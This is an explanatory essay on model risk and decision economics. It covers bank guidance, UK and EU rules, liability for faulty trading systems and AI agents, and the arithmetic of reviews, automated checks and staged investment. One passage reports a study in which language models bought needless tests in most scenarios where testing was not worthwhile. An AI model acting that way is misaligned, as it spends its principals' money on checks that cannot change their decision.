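The obvious control is to require a second person's approval before anyone can change a live setting. A program can also compare the settings in use with the last approved set every day and report any difference to someone outside the modelling team. A code review like the one AXA Rosenberg needed might not have helped at Two Sigma, because it would have happened before the changes. People at Two Sigma knew about the weakness for over four years, so the firm also needed a list of known problems with a named person and a deadline for each.

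AI forecasters have similar settings, including the prompt, the list of permitted sources and the formula that adjusts the final probability. If someone switched off Bridgewater's correction, for example, a 67% forecast would go back to 60%, but the research would look the same.

### Effective challenge

Two months after the AXA Rosenberg order, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Much of it concerns model validation, or testing by people who did not build the model and do not profit from its use.

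The guidance's central principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error was competent and wanted to fix it, but had no influence over the chairman. Zillow's pricing analysts seem to have been in the same position when the company's system overrode them. Validation by a junior analyst is therefore unlikely to achieve much when the chief executive favours the model.

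Under SR 11-7, validators first examine whether the model's design suits its purpose. For the supermarket memo, they might ask whether a formula that assumes constant growth forever is appropriate for a small grocery chain. Once the model is in use, they check that it still works as intended and compare it with alternatives. They could ask a language model the same fifty questions after every update and see whether the answers have changed.

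Validators also compare forecasts with outcomes. Suppose a system gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events and 58 of them happen. If the system were calibrated, the chance of 58 or fewer happening would be below 1%, so this is good evidence of overconfidence. Six out of ten would be almost no evidence, because a calibrated system would get six or fewer about 35% of the time. For models with long horizons, SR 11-7 recommends adding early-warning measures over shorter periods, much as the supermarket chain could check after a year whether the rival's managers have stayed.

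### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026, US regulators withdrew SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces its replacement, SR 26-2, which keeps the general approach but which regulators expect to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers whether a model is conceptually sound and how its results compare with outcomes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it.

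The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The OCC says it excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model of loan defaults but not a language model that recommends a $40 million loan, even though the language model's errors are harder to predict.

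Banks still need controls on the language models they use. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on tools outside the guidance. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors can still object when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) concerns a separate consultation on the risks of relying on outside firms.

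PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

The OCC followed in November with a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency adopted "super intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence after a recent executive order. The framework advises examiners and covers testing, documentation, auditability and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it suggests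 adapting validation to models that change often or give different answers each time. Regulators had no reason to consider such models when they issued SR 11-7 in 2011.

The OCC (2026) suggests that the strictness of a system's controls could depend on what happens if it fails and how much it can do without a person, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may need stricter controls than a powerful model that only drafts memos. The same reasoning is useful well beyond banking. For example, a supermarket chain that uses one model for both weekly stock orders and acquisitions should validate it separately for each.

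### Rules in the UK and the EU

British supervisors define a model more broadly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published model risk principles that took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The definition of a model includes systems with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it can cover a language model that writes a credit memo. Under the principles, banks should have their models independently validated and make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The principles are expectations rather than formal rules, but supervisors can hold banks to them, which makes them stronger than SR 26-2.

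The EU's 2024 AI Act sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including automatic logging and oversight by people who understand automation bias. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not those that forecast share prices or advise on buying a company. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

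Older EU rules on algorithmic trading are more relevant to large bets. Since 2018, they have required investment firms that use trading algorithms to test them, validate them every year and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Firms must also record the date and nature of every material change to the software, who made it and who approved it. Such a record would make unapproved changes, like those at Two Sigma, easy to notice. The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU.

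None of these rules sets out how a supermarket chain should decide on an acquisition. The chain can still borrow the parts that take little work, such as naming an owner for each model and recording who approved each change.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

A company that bets its own money on its own model normally bears the loss, as Zillow did. When it relies on an outside manager or supplier, who bears the loss depends mostly on the contract and on what that party promised.

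The dispute over a trading system called K1 shows how unclear those promises can be. In 2017 VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li, hired the Monaco-based manager Tyndaris to run an account without human intervention. K1 was supposed to analyse news and social media, predict market sentiment and produce trading signals. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) reports that the account lost about $22 million after trading began in December 2017, including $20 million on one day in February 2018. VWM demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

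Much of the argument concerned the stop-loss, a limit at which a system automatically closes a losing position. On the day of the large loss, the market recovered within hours. Li's lawyers called the limit crude. Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune* gives three incompatible accounts of who was supposed to set the limit. Li said K1 would calculate it every day. Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris said he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said it was not designed to set stop-losses.

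The trial was due in mid-2020, but the court seems never to have ruled on who was right. An audit trail would probably have shown how Tyndaris set the limit that day, but it could not have shown what Costa told Li before the contract. A buyer should therefore get a written description of what the system decides, what people decide and how the supplier tested it.

Courts have been reluctant to treat trading software as responsible for its trades. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), heard by the Singapore International Commercial Court, a fault on Quoine's currency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs made a contract. It looked at what the programmer had known and intended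 when writing the software, and found that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. As Simmons & Simmons point out, the judge relied on the program being largely deterministic, so that the same inputs would produce the same trades. It's unclear how a court would apply this reasoning to a language model, whose developers could not have foreseen a particular trade.

In a small Canadian case from 2024, a tribunal rejected an airline's argument that it was not responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, and ordered it to compensate the passenger. Blaming a model for a bad trade probably wouldn't protect a fund manager either, but the client would usually still have to prove that the manager broke a promise or failed to take reasonable care. A loss alone doesn't prove either, because even perfectly calibrated 70% forecasts are wrong three times in ten.

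False claims about AI are easier to pursue legally. *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal* (Ruscoe, 2025) reports on a self-styled fund manager who pleaded guilty to deceiving investors with claims of AI-driven trading. But winning such a case doesn't guarantee that investors recover their money.

Retail customers have even less protection when a real system makes a mistake. In 2026 Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed their published terms and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, but the company does not supervise the agents customers connect. The US scheme that protects brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades the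 customer never wanted.

Finder also describes a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee gave $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it tried to send a stranger a small tip but sent its entire balance, by then worth about $250,000. A transfer limit that the model could not change would have prevented most of the loss, which no contract or insurer was likely to cover.

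New laws may not help much with purely financial losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for harm such as injury and property damage, even without negligence. It does not cover a purely financial loss such as a failed investment. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage.

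Suppliers also commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8. If a company spent $40 million on a drug programme because of a forecast at that price, it could recover at most $8 under such a limit. Even Deloitte, with a far larger contract, refunded only part of its fee after its report was found to contain invented sources. A company can try to negotiate a higher limit, access to the supplier's logs and notice before the model changes. If the supplier refuses, the company should size the investment assuming it will bear the whole loss.

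## How much checking a bet deserves, and committing money in stages

A company that will bear the whole loss from a bet can pay for checks beforehand to make a loss less likely. Claim-by-claim review, a blind second analysis and independent validation all cost money, so the company has to decide how much of each to buy. It can make that decision with the same arithmetic it uses for the bet.

### A $0.5 million check on a $50 million project

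Suppose a supermarket chain wants to start home delivery in 50 towns. The project costs $50 million and returns $80 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it breaks even at a 62.5% chance of success (50 ÷ 80). A model forecasts a 70% chance, which gives an expected gain of 0.7 × $80 million − $50 million = $6 million.

Now suppose there is a 15% chance that the analysis contains a serious error, such as a misread delivery cost, and that the true chance of success is then 40%. Going ahead in that case has an expected loss of $18 million. The project's expected value falls to:

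0.85 × $6 million − 0.15 × $18 million = $2.4 million

For $0.5 million, reviewers can catch 80% of such errors, and the chain will cancel the project if they find one:

0.85 × $6 million − 0.15 × 0.2 × $18 million − $0.5 million = $4.1 million

The check therefore adds about $1.7 million on average. It also lowers the chance of losing the whole $50 million from 34.5% to 27.3%, so a chain that could barely survive the loss should be willing to pay more for the check than these averages justify.

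In general, if the company would otherwise go ahead:

value of a check = e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × G − fee

Here e is the chance of a serious error, d the share of errors the check catches, and L the expected loss from going ahead despite one. The middle term is the cost of false alarms, where f is the share of sound analyses the check wrongly rejects and G is the expected gain from a sound project. The table changes one assumption at a time:

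| Assumption | Value of the check |
|---|---|
| As above | +$1.7 million |
| Project is a tenth of the size, same fee | −$0.3 million |
| 3% chance of an error | −$0.1 million |
| 25% chance of an error | +$3.1 million |
| 40% chance of an error | +$1.7 million |
| 10% of sound analyses rejected | +$1.2 million |
| 40% of sound analyses rejected | −$0.4 million |
| Three months' delay, each month costing 1% of the return | +$0.2 million |

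At this fee, the check pays for itself on projects above about $12 million. A check is worth most when the decision is close. Here that happens when the chance of an error is 25%, because the unchecked project then has an expected value of zero. Above 25%, the chain would refuse the project without a check, so the check is useful only because it might show that the analysis is sound.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

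If the chief executive will launch home delivery whatever the reviewers find, the check is worth −$0.5 million. The reviewers have a 12% chance of finding an error, which would lower the chance of success to 40%. Otherwise it rises to 69%. The average is still 65.5%, as it was before the check, so a chief executive who launches in both cases gains nothing from their findings. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that rely on stored information, proves the general point that information has no value if it can't change the decision, and credits it to a 1966 paper by Howard.

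Language models often buy unnecessary checks. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether seven models could decide when to rely on an imperfect partner and when to pay for a test, given the rules and prices. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to test, but Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they were free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Some models can do this well, since GPT-5.6 Sol made every decision correctly in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Before paying for a check that a model recommends, a company can ask which result would lead it to cancel the project.

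No check is worth more than a perfect check would be. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) calculates this limit for a model that inspects radiographs. For one project with 100 images of a particular defect, further testing of the model was worth up to £5,107. In another scenario, further testing was worth nothing, even though the model was imperfect, because knowing more about its reliability was not expected to change the plan. For the delivery project, a perfect check of the analysis would save 0.15 × $18 million = $2.7 million, so the chain should never pay more than that for any check.

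### How many errors reviewers catch

An 80% catch rate is optimistic for one person. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that people working alone found 50% to 60% of the errors that researchers had planted in spreadsheets. Group inspections of software found 70% to 80%.

Suppose each reviewer catches 55% of serious errors, independently of the others. The first reviewer saves the chain $1.5 million on average. The second catches 55% of what the first missed, which brings the total to 80% and saves another $0.7 million. A third would save only $0.3 million. If each charges $0.5 million, the chain should hire two. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first, the second may not be worth the fee.

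The 15% chance of a serious error is harder to estimate. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 AI agents build financial models from scratch. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the best agent answered every question correctly only 59% of the time. A single wrong answer counted as a failure, but many wrong answers would barely affect an investment decision, so the rate of serious errors must be lower than 41%. Even so, 15% doesn't look pessimistic for a complex analysis.

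The checks that agents build into their own work are a poor substitute for a reviewer. Poeltl and colleagues found that these checks mostly compare figures within the same workbook. In dozens of workbooks, the main error flag could show "OK" while some checks behind it were broken.

### What to do with an alarm

Automated checks cost much less than people, but false alarms can make them useless. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two automated checks on 357 answers that AI agents gave to financial questions, of which 190 were wrong. One check was a language model acting as judge, and the other, FinVerify, had a language model organise the evidence and applied fixed rules to test it. The judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers but rejected only 12 right ones. FinVerify rejected 135 wrong answers, but it also rejected 65 right ones and gave no verdict on 67 answers.

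The table applies these rates to the delivery project, leaving out the cost of running the tools and treating "no verdict" as permission to go ahead. The last column assumes that a person can settle each alarm correctly for $0.2 million:

| Check | Errors stopped | Sound analyses rejected | Value if every alarm cancels the project | Value if a person reviews each alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 37% | 7% | +$0.6 million | +$1.0 million |
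| FinVerify | 71% | 39% | −$0.1 million | +$1.8 million |

FinVerify stops nearly twice as many errors as the judge, but using it as an automatic veto is worse than having no check, because 85% of analyses are sound and it rejects so many of them. If a person reviews its rejections, it becomes more useful than the judge. The exact figures will not carry over to other systems, because Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify's rules around the same 190 errors, gave it filing tables that the judge could not see, and ran both on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

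People should also review some analyses that have not been flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, lowering the AI's detection rate from 100% to 60% cut the number of jurisdictions that met their error target from 21 to 17. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, the same drop in detection cut the number only from 27 to 25.

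### What a pilot can reveal

A perfect check of the delivery analysis is worth $2.7 million, but knowing for certain whether the project will succeed would be worth about $17 million. Most of the uncertainty is about customers, and reading won't remove it, though a pilot might.

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives an example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value after costs is −$10, so nobody should fund it outright. But an investor might first be able to run an experiment that has a 10% chance of a good result. If the result is good, the project then has a 10% chance of success and an expected value of $890 after costs. If it is bad, the investor walks away. The experiment is therefore worth up to 10% × $890 = $89, and the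 investor can expect to profit if it costs less than that.

The chain could first launch home delivery in five towns, spending $5 million of the $50 million. Suppose a project that would succeed has a 90% chance of passing this pilot, and one that would fail has a 30% chance. If the project starts with a 65.5% chance of success, the pilot has a 69% chance of passing, which would raise the project's chance of success to 85%. If the pilot fails, the chance of success falls to 21% and the chain stops.

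expected value = 0.59 × $80 million − 0.693 × $45 million − $5 million = $11 million

The 0.59 is the chance that the project passes the pilot and then succeeds. The staged plan is worth more than four times the $2.4 million from committing everything at once.

With this pilot planned, the $0.5 million review is no longer worth buying, because it would lower the expected value by about $0.4 million. Even if the analysis contains the serious error, starting the pilot has an expected loss of only $0.5 million, so the review could prevent little further loss. If good and bad projects were equally likely to pass the pilot, it would provide no information, and the review would be worth buying again.

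Sometimes the best first stage is to wait. Suppose a court will decide within a year whether delivery drivers are employees, and its ruling is equally likely to raise the project's chance of success to 85% or lower it to 46%. Waiting lets the chain invest only after a favorable ruling, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $18 million = $9 million, or $8.2 million after discounting by 10% for the delay. Investing today has an expected value of $2.4 million, which is positive but not enough reason to invest now.

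### Thresholds and stopping rules

A staged plan for the delivery project might look like this:

| Stage | New money | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded forecasts for 20 towns where rivals already deliver | none | Smaller errors than a forecast from past growth |
| Pilot in 5 towns | $5 million | 1,000 orders a week per town after six months |
| 15 more towns | $15 million | Orders hold up and delivery costs less than $6 per order |
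| Last 30 towns | $30 million | — |

Twenty recorded forecasts can expose a very poor system, though they are far too few to confirm a small edge.

The chain has to choose the measure of success before the pilot starts. Suppose managers instead wait for the results and continue if orders, revenue or customer satisfaction is good. If the three measures are unrelated and a failing project has a 30% chance of passing each, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one. In the example, choosing the measure afterwards lowers the plan's value from $11 million to about $7.7 million.

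Money already spent should not count in the decision, so the later thresholds look surprisingly low. After the pilot, the chain needs a 56% chance of success to justify the remaining $45 million. Once it has spent $20 million, it needs only 37.5%. This reasoning is correct, but managers can use it to justify continuing almost anything, so the plan also needs a limit on total spending and a final date.

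Kerr and colleagues note that large corporations often struggle to end failing projects, partly because managers fear for their careers and partly because the corporation can keep funding the projects for a while. Venture capital firms often bring in a new investor at each funding round, so that someone without a stake in the earlier decisions judges the startup. The supermarket chain could similarly have someone outside the delivery team decide whether the pilot passed.

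### Drug trials and venture capital

Drug companies test a new medicine in phases, with the most expensive trials last. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate the average cost of each phase and the share of drugs that go on to the next step. For 100 drugs that start human trials, their figures imply:

| Phase | Cost per drug | Drugs entering | Total cost | Share that go on |
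|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.1 million | 100 | $0.7 billion | 60.2% |
| 2 | $21.0 million | 60 | $1.3 billion | 35.9% |
| 3 | $89.3 million | 22 | $1.9 billion | 65.5% |

The total is $3.9 billion, whereas putting all 100 drugs through every phase would cost $11.7 billion and produce the same 12 or 13 approvals. But the phases take about seven years from the first human trial to approval. Counting the return investors could have earned elsewhere over all of development raises the average cost of an approved drug from $516 million to $879 million.

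Venture capital firms invest in stages because they can't tell in advance which start-ups will succeed. Kerr and colleagues examined the scores that partners at one successful firm gave to companies when they first invested. The correlation between score and eventual return was only 0.1. Across US start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009, about 55% ended at a loss, while 6% produced about half of the total return. Investors seem to check in more often where they know least. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 venture-backed companies and found more frequent monitoring in industries with fewer physical assets and more research spending.

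### When staging fails

An opportunity may disappear while the company waits. In the court example, waiting a year is better unless the chance of losing the project to a rival in that time is above 71%. A start-up that raises funds in stages may also get good results and still find no investors because market conditions have worsened. Raising more at once protects it, but makes it harder for investors to stop. A large company can avoid this problem by reserving the full $50 million at the start and releasing the next portion only when a stage succeeds.

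Some bets can't be made in stages. A supermarket chain can't buy a tenth of a rival to find out whether combined purchasing will save money. Kerr and colleagues describe the same problem in renewable energy, where a company may have to build a large plant to show that its technology works at an acceptable cost. Venture investors lost money on such companies and largely withdrew. Simulation can sometimes replace the first stage. The nuclear start-up Terrapower, for example, tested its reactor design on supercomputers. In an acquisition, the buyer can make part of the price depend on later profits. Otherwise, the review before signing is the only protection, so it deserves a larger budget than it would if a pilot were possible.

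Trading pilots can succeed because they are small. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, studied every trading account in the liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They found that the price moves with the square root of the order's size:

price move = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

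The constant c averaged 0.84. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the same pattern in Apple shares, with c between 0.63 and 0.77. Under this pattern, an order 100 times as large moves the price about 10 times as far, so the total cost of that movement is about 1,000 times as high.

Suppose a stock trades $100 million a day with a daily volatility of 2%, and a model can find purchases that gain an average of 0.2%. If the trader pays two thirds of the price move on average:

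| Order | Gain before impact | Cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20 | $1 | $19 |
| $1 million | $2,000 | $1,100 | $900 |
| $10 million | $20,000 | $35,500 | −$15,500 |

The pilot keeps 95% of its gain, but no order size earns much more than $900. Someone who scaled up the pilot's result in proportion would expect $19,000 from the largest order. The trader should estimate the impact of the full order before the pilot and increase the size in steps. Prediction markets are often thinner still. According to Le, the typical political market on Kalshi had only 127 trades, and the typical market on any other subject there had no more.

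### Does checking defeat the purpose?

AI analysis is attractive because it is fast and cheap, and heavy checking removes both advantages. Brian Kelly, founder of Bracket22, a trading firm with one human and four AI agents, puts the agents' running costs at $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for an earlier fund with seven or eight employees. A single $0.5 million review would cost more than running the agents for a decade. Kelly's figures come from *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, which adds that he has not disclosed the firm's returns.

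*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this pressure will grow. Computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while slow feedback and scarce expertise make verification more expensive, so companies use work they haven't verified and hidden risks accumulate.

Buyers should compare the fee for a check with the stake, not with the price of the forecast. In the delivery example, the check saves about 4.3 cents per dollar staked before its fee. On a $50 million project that is $2.2 million, even if the forecast cost $8. On a $1,000 bet with the same odds it is $43, which would pay for an automated check but not for an expert. A thousand such bets from the same system justify spending up to $43,000 on checks, so it makes sense to test the system thoroughly once instead of checking each bet. If the AI analysis replaces a $1 million consultants' report, the chain can pay for the $0.5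 million check and still save almost half the consultants' fee.

By the same reasoning, the check on the delivery project is worth buying unless the delay creates more than a 36% chance of losing the opportunity. A three-week review will rarely create that much risk for a project that takes years. For a mispriced contract that will be gone in an hour, the chance is close to 100%, so the bettor should skip the review and keep the stake small.

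The objection holds when expertise is very expensive. If the check cost $3 million, the chain should go ahead without it, because the unchecked project still has a positive expected value. That conclusion depends on the 15% error rate, which managers may underestimate. A chain that believes the rate is 3% will skip the $0.5 million check and lose an average of $1.7 million per project. It can test its belief without delaying any project by having reviewers examine 20 randomly chosen past analyses. If the true rate is 15% and the reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one.
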